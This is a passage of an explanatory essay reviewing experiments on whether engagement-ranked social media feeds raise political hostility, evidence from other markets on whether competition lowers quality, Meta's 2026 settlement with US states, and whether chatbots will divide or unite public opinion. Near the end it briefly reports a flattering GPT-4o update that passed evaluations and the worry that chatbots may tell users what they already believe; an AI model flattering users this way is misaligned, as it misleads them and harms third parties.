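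The accounts people followed may explain why the effect went only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer by news organisations. People who turned the ranking on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see if they go back to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had turned the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who hadn't.

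The result depends on the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, who may differ from other users. They were older and better educated, and had chosen not to use the default feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for personality. Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats changed very little. The shift in a conservative direction may be specific to X under Elon Musk, although an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

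### Dislike of the other party

The largest early tests of affective polarisation took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users. In separate experiments, they put posts in chronological order, cut out reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw, and it made them use the platforms less.

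These changes were broad, and a chronological feed can still contain plenty of hostility, as it did on Twitter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts specifically. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American X users whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other side. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

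After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added extra ones to another's for a week. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds. Participants then rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The margin of error around each estimate runs from almost zero to more than four degrees.

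People who saw more hostile posts also felt angrier while reading, and those who saw fewer felt less angry, by about five points out of 100 in each case. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Almost three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

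The experiment shows that hostile posts can raise affective polarisation. It also suggests that a week of better ranking can have only a limited effect. The extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen, but they warmed to their opponents by only two degrees.

Stray and colleagues tested gentler feeds over a longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people who used the desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the normal ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Two of these moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and one of the two also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, posts that both parties' supporters would probably value, or news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

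Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly about their own. On the broader index of polarisation that Stray and colleagues chose in advance, the drop was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

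An effect this small could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and if a treatment has no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the change on the thermometer was close to what Piccardi and colleagues had found, which suggests the effect is real. The extension did not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing a platform's whole service might have a larger effect.

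### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the experiments are set side by side.

| Study | Platform | Change | Duration | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta election studies | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order, fewer reshares and other broad changes | Up to three months for the chronological feed | No detectable effect |
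| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Minutes | Worse immediately after ranked tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking turned on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five rankings that favour constructive posts or news | Up to six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

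The experiments that changed affective polarisation selected posts by their content. Most of those that found no change altered the order of the whole feed, which removes some hostile posts and brings in others. When X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment turned on the ranking algorithm, they saw more posts from activists but also more entertainment, and the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

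Timing also matters, because Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after reading a tweet, and irritation at the other party can fade by the next day. Feelings about parties are also harder to change than views on a particular issue, so seven weeks may be enough to change someone's opinion of Zelensky but not of Democrats.

Turning off Meta's ranking may have had so little effect because the people in those experiments had used ranked feeds for years and had already chosen whom to follow. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that ranking affects people partly by influencing whom they follow, turning it off later is a poor way to measure its effects. They also cite a more drastic experiment, in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, though leaving also removed friends' posts, groups and everything else on the site.

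Platforms differ too. X is unusually political, so results from it may overstate the effects on platforms used mainly for recipes and holiday photos. Platforms can also change their software during an experiment without telling the researchers.

Even the positive results are small, and no change to the ranking moved feelings about the parties by more than about three degrees out of 100. These experiments could understate the effect of ranking everyone's feed in the same way, because each one changes the feeds of only scattered individuals. If anger gets attention from millions of people, politicians and journalists have a reason to write angrier posts. Those posts reach chronological feeds too, so the experiments compare people who are all affected. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would do more good than their experimental one, because writers would start to compete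 for a different kind of attention. That is plausible, but writers might also learn to make attacks that the new ranking wrongly classifies as reasonable.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Williams (2025) argues in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* that critics blame the software for opinions people already had. Newspapers and broadcasters used to decide which views reached a large audience, and the educated people who ran them kept out many popular ones, especially culturally conservative and populist views. Social media removed these gatekeepers. In Williams's view, it has mostly revealed such opinions and made them more respectable to express, and posts that appeal to them spread because audiences want them.

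Some of the best evidence that engagement-ranked feeds partly reflect readers' own taste comes from platforms where software has little influence on what people see. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) covers every post that linked to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, more than ten million in all. It compares posts by the same user, so that users with large followings do not distort the results. Links to the least reliable sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the most reliable ones. This happened on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which does not rank posts by engagement, which suggests that readers' preference for poor sources does not depend entirely on such ranking.

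The 7% is an average per post. Reliable news was far more common on these platforms and got much more engagement in total. Unreliable sites are not always hostile, so the finding bears only indirectly on division. Mosleh and colleagues could also count views on X, where low quality was only a fifth as strongly linked to views as to engagement. X may therefore have been limiting the reach of some of the content its users favored.

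Sceptics can also point out that affective polarisation in the United States was rising long before Facebook existed. By Stray and colleagues' figures, it has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of the research, reports that echo chambers, in which people hear only from those who agree with them, are smaller online than offline. It also suggests that digital media may make people think society is more polarised than it is.

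One reply is that people did not ask for the posts they were shown. Milli and colleagues compared the posts that the ranking chose for each person with recent posts from accounts that person followed. The ranked posts were more hostile, and people were less satisfied with the political tweets among them. Williams's argument from demand explains why such posts attract attention, but people can respond to posts they don't approve of. In the two-post example, the reader who replies to an insult helps to spread it while wishing it would go away.

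The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is a more direct challenge. They randomly assigned some people to see X's ranking, and those people ended up with different opinions and followed different accounts from the people who didn't see it. Because the assignment was random, opinions that people already held but hid should have been equally common in both groups. Williams could answer that the ranking mainly affected Republicans and independents, and may have made them more willing to express what they already half believed. The experiment can't distinguish new opinions from existing ones that people became more willing to express, but in either case the feed they saw caused the change.

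The history is also inconclusive. The trend began before social media, so social media cannot have started it, but it could have kept the trend going after other causes weakened. However, nobody has shown that ranked feeds account for a large part of the rise. The experiments support a modest version of the critics' claim, in which rankings add some hostility to what people read and the worst posts make them dislike their opponents slightly more.

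Mosleh and colleagues also found a kind of division that does not depend on how feeds are ranked. Conservative news got more engagement on platforms where most news was conservative, and liberal news got more where most was liberal. The researchers call these "echo platforms" and point to the people who left X for Bluesky after the 2024 election. If users choose among many rival platforms based on politics, a fragmented industry could help divide the public even if every feed were chronological. The study's data cover a single month, so they cannot show whether this sorting makes anyone more hostile.

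### Ranking for something other than engagement

The simplest alternative is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues built a new feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had judged. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the new feed had no better effect than Twitter's on how people felt about the two parties. People who say they want a more civil feed may mainly want fewer attacks on their own side.

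Milli and colleagues avoided this with a small change: when a person liked several tweets equally, they broke the tie in favour of those without hostility. The resulting feed contained much less hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked from the engagement ranking, so a platform with thousands of posts could probably do better.

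In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people reorder their feeds by choosing values rather than judging individual posts. In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, X users could generally pick out the version of their own feed that reflected their chosen values, though this became harder when they adjusted several values at once. The order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to X's order, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Epstein warned in the interview with 404 Media that feeds of this kind could become echo chambers of values.

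In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. They had selected participants who said they wanted reliable news but tended to engage with unreliable posts. When choosing for someone else, the participants picked more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study helps to explain the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with, but it can't show how common that gap is, because all the participants were selected for having it.

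Dropping the ranking altogether reduces how much people use a platform, which is an important concern for a company with competitors. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 82% of those who turned the ranking on used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The Meta studies also found that people used a chronological feed less.

Targeted changes reduced engagement much less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in visits, time spent, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts, although people who saw less hostility liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group. Stray and colleagues had a larger sample and could measure smaller differences. Their rankings reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X, which suggests that X's own ranking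 did not maximize the time people spent there.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news was among the most effective ways to reduce polarisation, but a company that judged rankings by user satisfaction might well drop it. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults reduced polarisation nearly as much, without a significant drop in satisfaction.

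A company might also gain users later by giving up some clicks now. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommending what people actually want, such as a sensational opinion piece, with recommending what they would ideally want, such as an even-handed report. People found the ideal recommendations less tempting and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that tested both versions for a week and counted only clicks would therefore choose the one its users valued less.

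## Whether more competition lowers quality in other markets

None of the experiments on social media feeds changed the number of companies, so they can't show whether competition causes bad designs. Economists have studied other markets where some sellers faced more rivals than others, or where a new rival arrived. More competition lowered quality in some of these markets and raised it in others.

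### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. Because the state fixes the price, garages have to compete for customers in other ways, and one way they can do so is by passing cars that should fail. The driver avoids a repair bill, and the garage keeps a customer whose repairs may be worth thousands of dollars a year. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say, so the pollution is an externality.

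In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so among 100,000 cars, one more rival meant about 70 fewer failures out of 7,000. That means roughly one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

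Cars in areas with more competing garages might be in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues adjusted for mileage, age, model and neighbourhood. They also compared cases where garages had more or less reason to cheat, or could cheat more or less easily.

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, whose tests are easier to fake | +0.25 |
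| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages | not clearly different from 0 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but the car's computer then shows that some self-checks are unfinished. The rules allow two unfinished checks in cars from 2000 or earlier and only one in newer cars. Competition made garages more lenient only with the older cars, where the rules make this trick easier. It had no such effect on garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose.

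Honest garages lost customers. Drivers whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The state tried to catch dishonest garages, but in 2010 its audits and drivers' complaints led to only 66 revoked licences and 109 suspensions.

However, competition explains only part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which was easier to fake, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. One more rival increases cheating only slightly. Many garages would presumably cheat to keep a customer's repair work even with no competitor nearby.

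Research on carmakers also links fiercer competition to more cheating, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. After the scandal, Sunil Chopra and his co-authors modeled this relationship, measuring competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

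Credit rating agencies face a similar temptation, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. A high rating lets a company borrow more cheaply, but investors can lose money if the rating is too high. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until Fitch became a serious competitor.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to study how competition affected the two older rating agencies. The older agencies' ratings rose as competition from Fitch increased. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and became worse at predicting which companies would default, which suggests that ratings didn't rise simply because companies had become safer borrowers.

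Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for some other reason. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) corrected for this problem and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for garages.

The effect of competition may also depend on the kind of rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. They gave lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share, even though DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

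### Rushed science

Scientists compete to publish first, and in most fields it is hard to tell whether hurried work is worse. Structural biology is an exception because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, has objective scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used facts known before a project began to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be part of a race between teams. They were also finished more than two months sooner and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the median to about the 24th percentile.

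Important proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups that aimed to cover many kinds of protein and cared less about publishing first. The quality of these groups' work fell less steeply as a structure's promise rose. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several sciences said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks when a randomly assigned description made a project sound more competitive.

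Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a whole new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Later work can replace a poor protein structure, unlike the disaster in the models of an AI race, which is assumed to be irreversible.

The scientists hurried even though the penalty for losing a race was modest. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that losing teams received 21% fewer citations. A race can therefore lower quality even when the runner-up keeps most of the reward.

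### Airlines, hospitals and recalled toys

The rate of fatal airline accidents in the United States continued to fall after the country began letting airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes in 1978, according to Rose's review *Fear of Flying?* (1992). Competition might still encourage airlines to save on maintenance, because passengers can't inspect an engine. In an earlier study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly at smaller airlines. That fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a firm with thin profits has less to lose by cheating on quality.

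Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied fatal airline accidents between 1960 and 1985. A serious accident reduced the value of the airline's shares by about 1% on average, much less than the accident cost society. Before deregulation, passengers hardly changed their bookings in response to an accident, and the evidence that they did after deregulation was weak. Safety rules, accident investigators and pilots' concern for their own lives probably did more than lost sales to keep flying safe.

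Boeing's 737 MAX shows how competition can make a product less safe even in a closely regulated industry. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and airlines wanted a plane their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. It left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manuals, and two crashes involving that system killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put heavy pressure on the programme. Airbus was Boeing's only major rival for planes of this size, so competition between just two companies can still lead them to rush dangerously.

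English hospitals are a more favourable example. From 2006, the government gave patients more choice of hospital and paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas with several hospitals within patients' reach to areas with few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die, and their treatment cost no more. New York's emissions market also had fixed prices, but drivers there benefit from choosing a lenient garage, unlike patients, who may die if they choose a bad hospital.

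Competition also tends to improve what customers notice immediately. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets facing more competition kept more goods in stock, though research on factories and other retailers found the opposite.

The evidence from product recalls is mixed. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that recalls of cars and drugs cost shareholders more than the direct expense of the recall, but later re-examinations of the car data found little sign of this. In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found that sales of the same kinds of toys fell that Christmas, even for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. When customers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, a careful company can lose sales because of a rival's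 mistake, which reduces its reward for being careful.

### Research that takes too long to pay off

Competition might also shorten a company's time horizon. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this with cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A company usually applies for a patent before it tests a drug on patients, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing. Trials for advanced cancer can finish quickly because many patients survive only a short time, while trials for early-stage cancer have to follow patients for much longer. If a company files its patent just before the trial, a three-year trial for advanced cancer leaves 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial for early-stage cancer leaves two.

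Between 1973 and 2011, about 17,000 trials tested treatments for cancers that had come back, and about 500 tested ways to prevent cancer. Prevention may be scientifically harder, so Budish and colleagues looked for long-term projects that did not need long trials. For leukaemia and other blood cancers, regulators often accept blood-test results as evidence that a drug works. Companies did more research on patients with these cancers who could expect to live for years. Publicly funded trials also favoured short projects less strongly than private ones did. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

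Companies avoid slow trials partly because competitors can copy a drug once its patent expires, so stronger protection from competition could encourage long-term research in this market. But impatient managers or investors would also lead companies to avoid slow trials, and Budish and colleagues could not fully separate the two causes.

People often blame the stock market for such impatience, and that charge matters for AI companies preparing to sell shares. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small cost to the company's value. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed American companies invested less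 than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was larger in industries where share prices reacted most to current earnings.

Other evidence points the other way. Using American tax returns, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) found that listed companies invested more in research than comparable private ones, perhaps because shareholders are more willing than banks to finance risky projects. Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that critics have accused American companies of short-term thinking since about 1980. If companies had neglected the future for so long, he argues, their profits should have declined by now, but they were near record levels. Investors also pay high prices for companies that have yet to make a profit.

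High profits don't settle the question, because they can also come from market power and don't reflect harm to people other than shareholders. The executives' answers are good evidence that some managers sacrifice long-term value to meet a quarterly target, but much weaker evidence that listed companies as a group plan less far ahead. None of these studies of listed companies varied how many rivals a company had in selling its products.

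### News for divided readers

Newspapers and television channels have long competed for audiences that disagree about politics. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who like news that confirms their beliefs. If readers' opinions were spread evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, a single newspaper at 0.5 would be on average 0.25 away from its readers. Two papers at 0.25 and 0.75 would halve that distance, so readers would be happier, but the left and the right would no longer read the same paper.

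In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, the two newspapers move even further apart. If they were similar, they would have to cut their prices to attract the same readers, so they differentiate themselves until both are more extreme than any of their readers. Someone who read both could still piece together an accurate account, much as a doctor could by consulting several AI systems with different biases, but few people with strong opinions want to read both.

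Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) reached a more hopeful result in a model where readers want accuracy. A news outlet slants its reports towards what readers already believe because this makes them think it is reliable. Competition reduces the slant if a rival is likely to reveal the facts. It should therefore reduce slant more in weather forecasts than in claims about whether a tax cut will help the economy ten years from now.

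Readers' demand affects newspapers' slant in practice. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured how often American newspapers used phrases favoured by one party in Congress, such as "death tax" for the tax on inheritances. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the differences between papers, and the owner's identity explained far less, so a change of owner would probably do little to alter a paper's slant.

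Two studies examined the effects of a new competitor entering a news market. Fox News reached some American towns before others, depending on which cable companies carried it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns and found that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. Cagé (2020) studied French local newspapers from 1944 to 2014. When a new paper entered a market, existing papers cut their staff and published less serious news, especially in areas where people had similar tastes, and voter turnout fell.

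These findings make it plausible that competition can give people different versions of events and leave less money for reporting, but they don't show that competition makes people dislike their political opponents. The effect of Fox News on votes came from one channel with a particular slant, and a new channel near the political centre might have had a different effect.

### Competition, market power and advertising on social media

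Many critics think social media suffered from too little competition. Dina Srinivasan makes this case in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019). When Facebook competed with MySpace and others, it promised users more privacy and sometimes backed down when they objected to tracking. After those rivals faded, it collected far more information about what people did elsewhere on the internet. Users could no longer easily leave, because their friends were all on Facebook.

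TikTok, by contrast, led Instagram to copy its format of short videos chosen by software, mostly from strangers. Instagram introduced Reels in 2020, and YouTube began to introduce Shorts a few weeks later. In July 2022 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that recommendations from accounts a user did not follow made up about 15% of the Facebook feed, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. He later said that AI recommendations had increased time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since Reels began.

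This is strong evidence that a rival can push companies towards a more absorbing design. In November 2025, federal judge James Boasberg rejected the government's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking, partly because the change had left Meta, TikTok and YouTube with such similar products. But a more absorbing design is not necessarily more divisive, since a feed of dance videos may keep people up at night without making them angrier about politics.

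In January 2018, Facebook began giving extra weight to comments and reactions when ranking posts, the change most often blamed for division. Facebook was dominant then, and TikTok did not yet have a large American audience. Facebook was worried that people were posting and commenting less, and rivals such as Snapchat may have added to that worry. But a company that sells advertising loses money when people lose interest, whether or not they switch to a competitor.

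Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in court in August 2026 that Meta earns nothing once people put its apps down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Advertising gives a company a reason to hold people's attention, competition can make it copy whatever holds attention best, and market power lets it treat users worse in ways that would otherwise drive them away. The history of social media contains evidence of all three effects, so removing one cause would probably not solve the whole problem.

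More competition may also fail because people use social media mainly to avoid being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. If all the students left together, the average student was willing to pay $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram.

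Compared with a world without TikTok, the average student is $28 worse off when everyone uses it. A student who is the only one to quit gives up another $59 of value and is $87 worse off. Students lose less by staying, so heavy use does not show that people are glad the product exists. About 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's would have preferred a world without the platform.

A healthier competitor would have trouble attracting such users, because anyone who switched alone would be left out. But a monopolist could also exploit the fear of being left out, so the study does not show that competition creates it. College students may also care more than other people about what their friends are doing, and four weeks is too short for new ways of keeping in touch to develop.

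### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled a case on trial in Oakland, California, in which four states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta denied this. The agreement covers 51 attorneys general, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). It guarantees the states about $12 billion over ten years and could bring them about $17 billion.

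Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes the company will make for under-18s. They will have a two-hour daily limit across both apps, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission, and a default block between midnight and 6 am. Notifications will be silent during school hours, except for direct messages and safety alerts. Teenagers can also choose a non-personalised feed. Most of these terms last ten years.

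About 30% of the settlement money depends on Meta's competitors. Meta says it will pay this part, $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching sum. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on each company. Accounts of the terms differ. Ortutay and Chan report that the two rivals would split the matching sum. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) includes Snap among the rivals, as did Connecticut's attorney general, according to Fortune (2026).

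Meta will also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily limit if its rivals accept similar rules. It says that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." Meta is describing a collective-action problem, in which each company would lose teenagers' time by acting alone.

The clause is consistent with that explanation, but Meta had other reasons to want it. AEI, an American think tank, points out that similar rules for Google and TikTok would reduce any disadvantage Meta suffers from its own. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) add in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal doesn't affect most of Meta's recommendation business. Keller calls the payment a bounty for state officials who impose rules on a company's competitors and has found no precedent for it.

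The price was also low for a company of Meta's size. Spread over ten years, $5.3 billion is $530 million a year, or about a quarter of 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The clause would pay for itself if limits on Meta's rivals kept that much revenue from moving to them, and Meta owes nothing extra if the rivals refuse. Meta's agreement therefore shows that it expected some benefit from binding its competitors, but not that it expected to lose many teenagers without those limits.

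The clause also doesn't show that competition led Meta to build addictive features in the first place. Meta accepted the two-hour limit and the midnight block regardless of what its rivals do, so the threat of a verdict was enough to overcome its fear of losing users over these two measures. Competition may have prevented only the stricter second stage. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement leaves out infinite scroll, which lets a feed continue without end.

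A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Keller finds TikTok's promises about product changes weak compared with Meta's. So far, Meta's example has led to a similar kind of deal, but without the same protection for teenagers.

### Who pays, who can judge quality and who is harmed

| Market | Who chooses or pays | What they can judge | Who bears the harm | Effect of competition |
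|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the exhaust | More cars wrongly passed |
| Credit ratings | Companies that issue bonds | How high the rating is | Investors | Higher and less accurate ratings in one study, no effect on their level in another |
| Protein structures | Journals and employers that reward being first | Who finished first, and quality if they check | Scientists who use or redo the work | Faster, poorer work |
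| English hospitals | Patients choose and the state pays | Some of the quality, with a doctor's help | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| American airlines | Passengers | Fares and delays, but little about safety | Mostly passengers and crew | Accident rates kept falling under safety rules |
| Social media | Advertisers pay and users choose | How enjoyable the feed is, but not how it affects them over time | Users, their friends and the wider public | Rivals copied an absorbing design |

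Competition worked best when the person choosing could recognise a bad choice and would suffer from it. Being able to judge the product was not enough by itself. New York's drivers knew which garages were lenient and chose them for that reason.

AI companies have both kinds of customers. A business that buys a coding assistant suffers if the code fails, so it resembles a patient choosing a hospital. A man who wants a chatbot to take his side against his sister is more like the driver, because he gets the answer he wanted and she bears part of the harm. The same company may sell to both, and competition could improve one product while making the other worse.

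Regulators can sometimes change the outcome without changing the number of competitors. New York's garages had the same number of rivals whether they tested a car from 2000 or 2001, but a stricter rule for newer cars made cheating harder. For those cars, additional rivals had almost no effect on how many passed.

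## Whether chatbots divide people or draw them together

A newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. It can give a Republican and a Democrat the same account of an event, or it can tell each of them what they already believe. Some writers expect chatbots to reduce political division and others expect them to deepen it, but both groups base their arguments on what AI companies will find profitable.

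### The case for convergence

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes technologies that make people's views of reality diverge from those that make them converge. The printing press made Europeans' views diverge, partly because it let them compare contradictory texts. American television news had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. A channel with dozens of competitors gains by standing out, but with so few channels, none gained much by being different, so all three stayed within a narrow range of respectable opinion.

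Matthews thinks chatbots resemble network television, because companies train them on much the same text and they answer a simple question in much the same way for everyone. In January 2026, an immigration officer in Minneapolis shot and killed a driver, Renee Good. Elon Musk said she had tried to run people over, according to Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026). When X users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, its answer contradicted him. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

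The philosopher Dan Williams has argued that social media mostly revealed opinions people already had. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026), he expects chatbots to give experts back some of the influence that social media took from them. His commercial reason is that AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence, which "cuts against" building systems that are partisan or wrong (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). False or dangerous answers also expose a company to lawsuits and bad publicity.

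Williams adds that a chatbot can answer follow-up questions for hours without making anyone feel looked down on. He expects only a modest effect. According to Hvylya's *Anti-social media*, he thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to reduce right-wing populism.

Vox illustrates the commercial argument with a law firm, which won't pay for an inaccurate case summary, however entertaining. A developer could try to sell an accurate model to law firms and a more comforting one to everyone else, but Vox doubts that developers could add much political bias to a model without making it perform worse. If Vox is right, competition for business customers would also make the public's chatbots more accurate.

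That may be too hopeful, because a developer can train separate versions of a model or give one model different instructions for different customers. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did well in the company's standard evaluations, so a model can become more agreeable without any obvious loss of ability. Vox itself warns that a company losing to rivals among business customers might try to attract consumers by flattering them.

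### The Financial Times analysis

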